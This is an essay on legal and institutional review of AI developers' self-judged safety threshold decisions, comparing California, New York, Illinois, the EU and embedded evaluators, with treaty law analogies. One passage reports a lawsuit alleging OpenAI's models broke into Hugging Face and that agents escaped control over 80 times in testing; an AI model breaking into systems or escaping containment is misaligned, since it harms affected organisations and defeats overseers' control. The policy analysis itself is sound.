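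Self-judgement may also make parties willing to accept rules at all. Schill and Briese regard this as the main function of self-judging clauses, because a state can enter a binding agreement while keeping a way out when its essential interests are at risk. The American acceptance of the ICJ's jurisdiction in 1946 is probably an example. Similarly, developers began to publish frameworks before any law required them to, and some included strict rules, such as Anthropic's commitment to pause. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky recalls hoping that governments would treat voluntary practices as a "floor" for regulation if there was enough political will. He thought these practices might be the best anyone could get otherwise.

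This willingness has limits. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company adopting every leading practice already in use among the twelve developers would score 54 per cent on their criteria, three times the current median. Most developers could therefore promise much more using only practices that already exist.

The most serious objection to outside review is that developers would respond by promising less. Anthropic and OpenAI both wrote less demanding texts for SB 53 than for their voluntary frameworks, at least on safeguards. Anthropic would probably never have promised to pause if an outsider could have ordered it to. In that case, a strict rule that a developer applies to itself might protect the public better than a weak rule that an outsider enforces.

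A strict rule that the developer judges alone will work better than a weaker rule judged by a reviewer only if the developer applies it faithfully enough. Suppose that a strict threshold covers ten dangerous models, and a weaker one, written with a reviewer in mind, covers only six of them. A reviewer who makes no mistakes would catch all six, so the strict threshold does better only if the developer correctly identifies at least seven of the ten. We cannot tell from the known cases whether developers are that reliable, for the same reason that we cannot calculate a rate of abuse from them.

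Lawmakers could reduce this problem by setting a minimum standard for every framework, which would limit how far developers could weaken their thresholds. Gallagher favours such substantive standards. But the policy analyst Dean Ball, whom she cites, thinks the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, and he considers it a strength of SB 53 that it does not try to. Gallagher agrees that policymakers should not write the technical details, but she does not want developers to write their own rules either.

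## Who can review a developer's decision, and by what standard

SB 53 lets developers set their own standards, but California's attorney general, and no one else, can seek a civil penalty when a developer breaks its safety framework (reprinted in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15*, 2025). Since January 2026, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue has had to publish such a framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company defines its thresholds and assesses its models against them (reprinted in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12*, 2025).

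The penalty section contains no good-faith defence, so a court would decide for itself whether a developer had complied. But the developer writes the text that the court applies. If a framework requires extra safeguards "when a model reaches the threshold", a court could examine the test results and find that the model had reached it. If the framework requires them "when we determine that a model has reached the threshold", a company that made no such determination could argue that it had no duty to add them. A court might still require an honest determination, as the ICJ required of France.

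SB 53 separately bars developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk, about how they manage it, or about their compliance with their framework. The ban does not cover a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. Suppose a company announces that its model is below a threshold and sincerely believes this, because nobody read the final week's test results. The exception would probably not protect the company, because it was honest but careless. A WTO panel that asked only for honesty and plausibility might let a similar mistake pass. Lawmakers added the exception when they amended the bill, according to an analysis for a California State Assembly committee, and also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

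### What California can find out

SB 53 gives the state some of the evidence it would need to review a developer's decision. At each release, a large developer publishes a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risk from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. It may redact published documents to protect trade secrets or public safety, among other reasons, but must keep the originals for five years. To get the full evidence behind a threshold determination, the attorney general has to demand it.

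California's dispute with OpenAI suggests that reviewing a developer's decisions can be slow. The attorney general opened an investigation after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and served a subpoena in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state sued on 16 November. The department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI says it has published technical reports, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards, according to Digital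 Compliance Bureau's blog post *California v. OpenAI*.

The state brought this case under its unfair competition and nuisance laws. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the break-in. One likely reason is that lawmakers had narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

As of early December 2026, no court or regulator appears to have ruled on a threshold determination. The California lawsuit mainly concerns how OpenAI tested and contained its models, and the Midas Project's complaints under SB 53 have not led to a public ruling.

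### New York's office and Illinois's auditors

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and copies most of SB 53, including the exception for honest and reasonable statements. But under the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), a developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" its thresholds, whereas in California it must describe only how it "approaches" them. A vague description could therefore be harder to defend in New York.

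New York is creating an office within its Department of Financial Services to carry out the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The office can write rules and consider further reporting requirements, so it could perhaps require developers to report each time they find that a model is below a threshold, but it cannot overturn those findings. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

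Illinois will be the first American state to require annual independent audits. Its governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, but the audits do not begin until 2028, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor may see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result.

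The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its duties, which include following its own framework, and describes any material deviations. An auditor could easily report that required safeguards were missing, but it is harder to review a developer's decision about whether a threshold has been met. If the framework leaves that decision to the company, the auditor could confirm that the right people met, read the right results and recorded a decision, without assessing whether the decision was sound. Anthropic already commissions this kind of procedural check.

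The Illinois auditor cannot issue orders to the developer. The developer redacts the audit report before publishing it, and the attorney general receives the redacted copy. The act exempts complete copies from public-records requests, so lawmakers seem to have expected officials to obtain them sometimes. But it gives officials no direct right to a complete copy.

### The European AI Office

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office. Martino Lena (2026) explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the office can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. Under the act, those measures can include restricting or recalling a model, and the Commission can fine a company that refuses. The office can therefore test a model itself and take it off the market,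 a combination of powers that none of the American state laws provides.

In practice, enforcement relies on the Code of Practice, a voluntary text whose signatories are presumed to comply with the act. The Code requires companies to justify some choices, such as their criteria for acceptable risk, but Martino Lena argues that the companies still decide how much justification is enough.

Her example is GPT-6 Astra, which sometimes refused requests during tests of what it could do. A refusal might mean that the model was unable to help or that it was unwilling. OpenAI took the cautious approach of counting refusals as successes, which treated the model as capable. A company that counted them as failures would report a lower score for the same model. Martino Lena argues that OpenAI disclosed this choice but did not have to identify it as a judgement, so outsiders may not realise that they could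 dispute it.

### Reviewers whom developers invite in

The outsiders with the closest access to developers' evidence were invited by the developers. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These assessors also publish independently, but each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

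OpenAI's terms look weaker. A delay of a few weeks can do more harm than a redaction if the company releases the model in the meantime, and an assessor with a fixed scope may never reach the decision most worth examining. But the comparison with banks also makes Anthropic's arrangement look stronger than it is. A bank examiner works for an authority that can order the bank to change course, and the bank cannot dismiss the examiner. METR works inside Anthropic under a voluntary commitment, which Anthropic could presumably withdraw.

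According to Anthropic's page of policy updates, its Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request an outside review of any risk report, and Anthropic must brief the trust regularly. This power is useful because the trust can use it even if Anthropic has not found that a model crossed a threshold. However, the trust can only trigger a review, and the policy does not let it replace Anthropic's determination.

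Employees may know about a doubtful determination before any reviewer does. In early 2026, Anthropic expanded its channels for reporting breaches of its policy and added a way for staff to ask informally whether something might be a breach. The Illinois act requires large developers to accept anonymous reports, give the person who made a report monthly updates, and share the reports with directors every quarter. SB 53 also requires an anonymous channel and protects certain employees who have reasonable cause to report a serious danger or a violation, according to the California Legislature's summary of the bill.

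The main weakness of these whistleblower protections is that they cover only some employees. Illinois gives its special protection to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer without those duties who overhears that managers ignored a test result would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility in California too.

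| Reviewer | What starts a review | Evidence | Standard | What it can order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California attorney general | Own decision | Published reports, subpoenas | Court decides compliance; statements must be honest and reasonable to be excused | Nothing directly; can ask a court for penalties |
| New York attorney general, from 2027 | Own decision | Published reports, and reports that the new office may pass on | As in California | As in California, with higher penalties for repeat violations |
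| Illinois auditor, from 2028 | Annual duty | Unredacted documents | Substantial compliance | Nothing |
| EU AI Office | Own decision | Documents and its own tests | Compliance with the AI Act | Corrective measures |
| METR at Anthropic | Standing access | Much of what employees see | METR's own judgement | Nothing |
| OpenAI's assessors | Agreement with OpenAI | Whatever the agreed scope covers | Assessors' own judgement | Nothing |
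| Reviewer requested by Anthropic's trust | Trust's request | Anthropic's risk report | Reviewer's own judgement | Nothing |

A reviewer's independence depends on who chooses the reviewer as well as who pays. An Illinois developer both hires and pays its auditor, who may want the contract again next year. New York and Illinois also charge developers for the cost of running their new laws, but a developer cannot hire a different agency, so paying gives it little influence. METR, a nonprofit, has said that it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, but it still needs their permission to see internal evidence. It works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, which suggests that few organisations are ready to do this work.

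### One invented decision under four standards

Suppose a company's framework requires stronger safeguards if a model lets novices complete at least twice as many steps of a laboratory procedure as they could without it. The company runs a trial with a harmless ten-step procedure. Novices complete 3.0 steps on average without the model and 5.4 with it, which is 1.8 times as many. Because the trial is small, the true ratio could be anywhere from 1.4 to 2.3.

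The company keeps training the model and plans to release a new version in June. The June version scores 81 per cent on a written test of laboratory troubleshooting, compared with 62 per cent for the March version. The company does not repeat the trial. It announces that the model is below the threshold because 1.8 is less than 2, and discloses that the trial used the March version.

If no one reviews the decision, it stands. A reviewer applying a good-faith standard would probably let it stand too, because the company was honest about its evidence and a result of 1.8 is a relevant reason for its conclusion.

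A reviewer applying a reasonableness standard asks whether a careful company could have reached this decision from this evidence. The reviewer would send the decision back, because the written test suggests that the June version is considerably better and the company ignored that result. The company could then repeat the trial or explain why the higher score did not matter.

A reviewer who decides the question from scratch runs a new trial on the June version. Novices now complete 6.3 steps with the model, 2.1 times as many as without it. The reviewer finds that the model has crossed the threshold, so the company must apply the stronger safeguards.

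Changing what the company did shows where the other differences lie:

| What the company did | No review | Good faith | Reasonableness | Deciding afresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relied on the March trial and ignored the higher test score | Stands | Stands | Sent back | Reversed |
| Repeated the trial in June, measured 1.9 and explained the test score | Stands | Stands | Stands | Reversed |
| Avoided a June trial because managers expected to exceed 2 | Stands | Rejected | Rejected | Reversed |

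In the middle case, the company and the reviewer both worked carefully, and the company got 1.9 while the reviewer got 2.1. With trials this small, that gap could easily be chance. A reviewer who decides afresh replaces the company's error with their own, which is an improvement only if the reviewer has better evidence or less reason to prefer one answer. Deciding afresh also requires access to the model, skilled staff and time.

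Reasonableness therefore seems the best standard for most threshold determinations. It catches carelessness, which good-faith review largely misses, without requiring the reviewer to repeat every test. Having the reviewer decide afresh makes more sense when wrongly finding that a threshold has not been met could contribute to many deaths and the reviewer can run its own tests before the release.

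### Drafting choices that the treaty cases suggest

A framework or a law can make any of these standards easier to apply by including objective criteria. The United States lost its WTO cases because Article XXI lists circumstances that a panel can check for itself. A threshold that requires novices to complete twice as many steps also gives a reviewer something objective to check, unlike one that refers only to "significant help". The drawback is that a number may measure the wrong thing, as xAI's limit on dishonesty arguably does, or become useless as models improve. One solution is to treat any model above the number as having crossed the threshold, whatever the company thinks, but still require a judgement about models below it.

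France faced almost no consequence for its unexplained refusal in the Borrel case, which suggests that a company should have to write down its reasons before acting on a determination and face a real consequence if it doesn't. Drafters could adopt something like Judge Yusuf's position and give a negative finding no effect until the company has recorded its reasons. However, writing reasons takes time, and staff who expect outsiders to read them may write defensively. The reasons could also reveal what a would-be attacker still needs. Giving the reviewer a full version and the public a shorter one would reduce that danger.

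Outsiders may never learn that a developer has cleared a model, so a law could require developers to notify a regulator whenever they find that a model is below a threshold. California's quarterly summaries of internal risk are close to such a requirement, but they can arrive long after the decision. Notices would tell officials about unreleased models, which creates a risk of leaks, and hundreds of routine notices could make the few important ones easy to miss. Limiting the duty to models that have reached an early warning level, such as Google's alert threshold, would help with both problems.

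The panel in Russia's case expected a state to explain more when its situation was further from war. The equivalent rule for a developer would be to explain more as a model gets closer to a threshold. In the invented trial, a result of 1.1 might need only a paragraph, while a result of 1.8 would need the range of uncertainty, the version tested and the strongest evidence against the finding. Under this rule, Anthropic would have had to say more than "not yet by a factor of 2" in August. But the rule would give companies a reason to choose tests that show a comfortable margin, so the reviewer would have to examine that choice too.

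Governments limited or blocked GATT panels, and they now appeal WTO reports to a body that cannot hear the appeals. Developers should not be able to obstruct a reviewer by choosing it without anyone else's agreement, vetoing its report or waiting for its deadline to pass. Under the proposal that the Institute for Security and Technology examined, a developer may release its model if the government's evaluation is late. Drafters could instead keep the stronger safeguards in place until the review ends. An understaffed reviewer would then delay safe models, and a mistaken one could delay them for a long time, so developers would need a quick way to appeal.

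Finally, a developer should not be able to amend a rule while it is making a decision under that rule. The United States tried something similar just before Nicaragua sued it, and the ICJ did not allow it. SB 53 does not prevent amendments made during a decision, because a developer has 30 days to publish a material change and its reasons. A ban on such amendments would sometimes force a company to apply a rule that its own tests had just shown to be faulty. Drafters could exempt changes that only add protection, though companies and critics will not always agree on which changes do.

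### The Carnegie report and Amodei's proposals

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report with Scott Singer as lead writer, defends the approach behind SB 53. Companies have most of the technical knowledge, so the state trusts them to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. *Trust but Verify* accepts that California still needs a stronger system for assessing developers, better information about serious incidents, and a response to AI that automates AI research.

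SB 53 currently relies more on trust than on verification. It requires no audit, and the Office of Emergency Services receives summaries that the companies write. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) quotes a warning from the state's own expert report that "transparency alone is insufficient." The report cites tobacco companies that distorted public understanding. The Carnegie paper is probably consistent with this warning, since it traces its approach to the same report. It is less clear whether verification can wait, because Anthropic already expects AI to double the pace of its progress and the Illinois audits are more than a year away.

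People also disagree about who should do the verifying. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that there are only about five frontier developers, so a government team could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. A government team would still have to recruit from a very small group of experts. Since working on the Carnegie report, one contributor has joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third the California office that receives developers' summaries. These moves show how easily the same people could end up writing the rules, applying them and working for the companies under review, though they do not discredit the contributors' work.

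Amodei proposes federal legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace the most advanced development. Under this proposal, the government could block risky training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to build the next one. The proposal goes well beyond Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which earlier in 2026 called for regular risk reports and at least one qualified independent evaluator. The power to block training would address the greatest weakness of METR and the Illinois auditors, who can criticise a decision but not stop it.

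David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic already has embedded evaluators and could meet such a duty more easily than a new competitor. But Anthropic would also lose its freedom to end the arrangement. Details such as who appoints the evaluators and whether smaller developers must host them would largely determine whether the law served the public or the company.

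Martino Lena objects that additional experts would still grade a developer against standards the developer set. She proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the points in a model's life cycle at which companies make value judgements, such as how to count refusals. Each company would have to state its choice at every point and give its reasons. The office could then compare companies and challenge those whose choices stand out. But it would not tell them what to choose, so a company could keep a lax threshold as long as it gave reasons for it.
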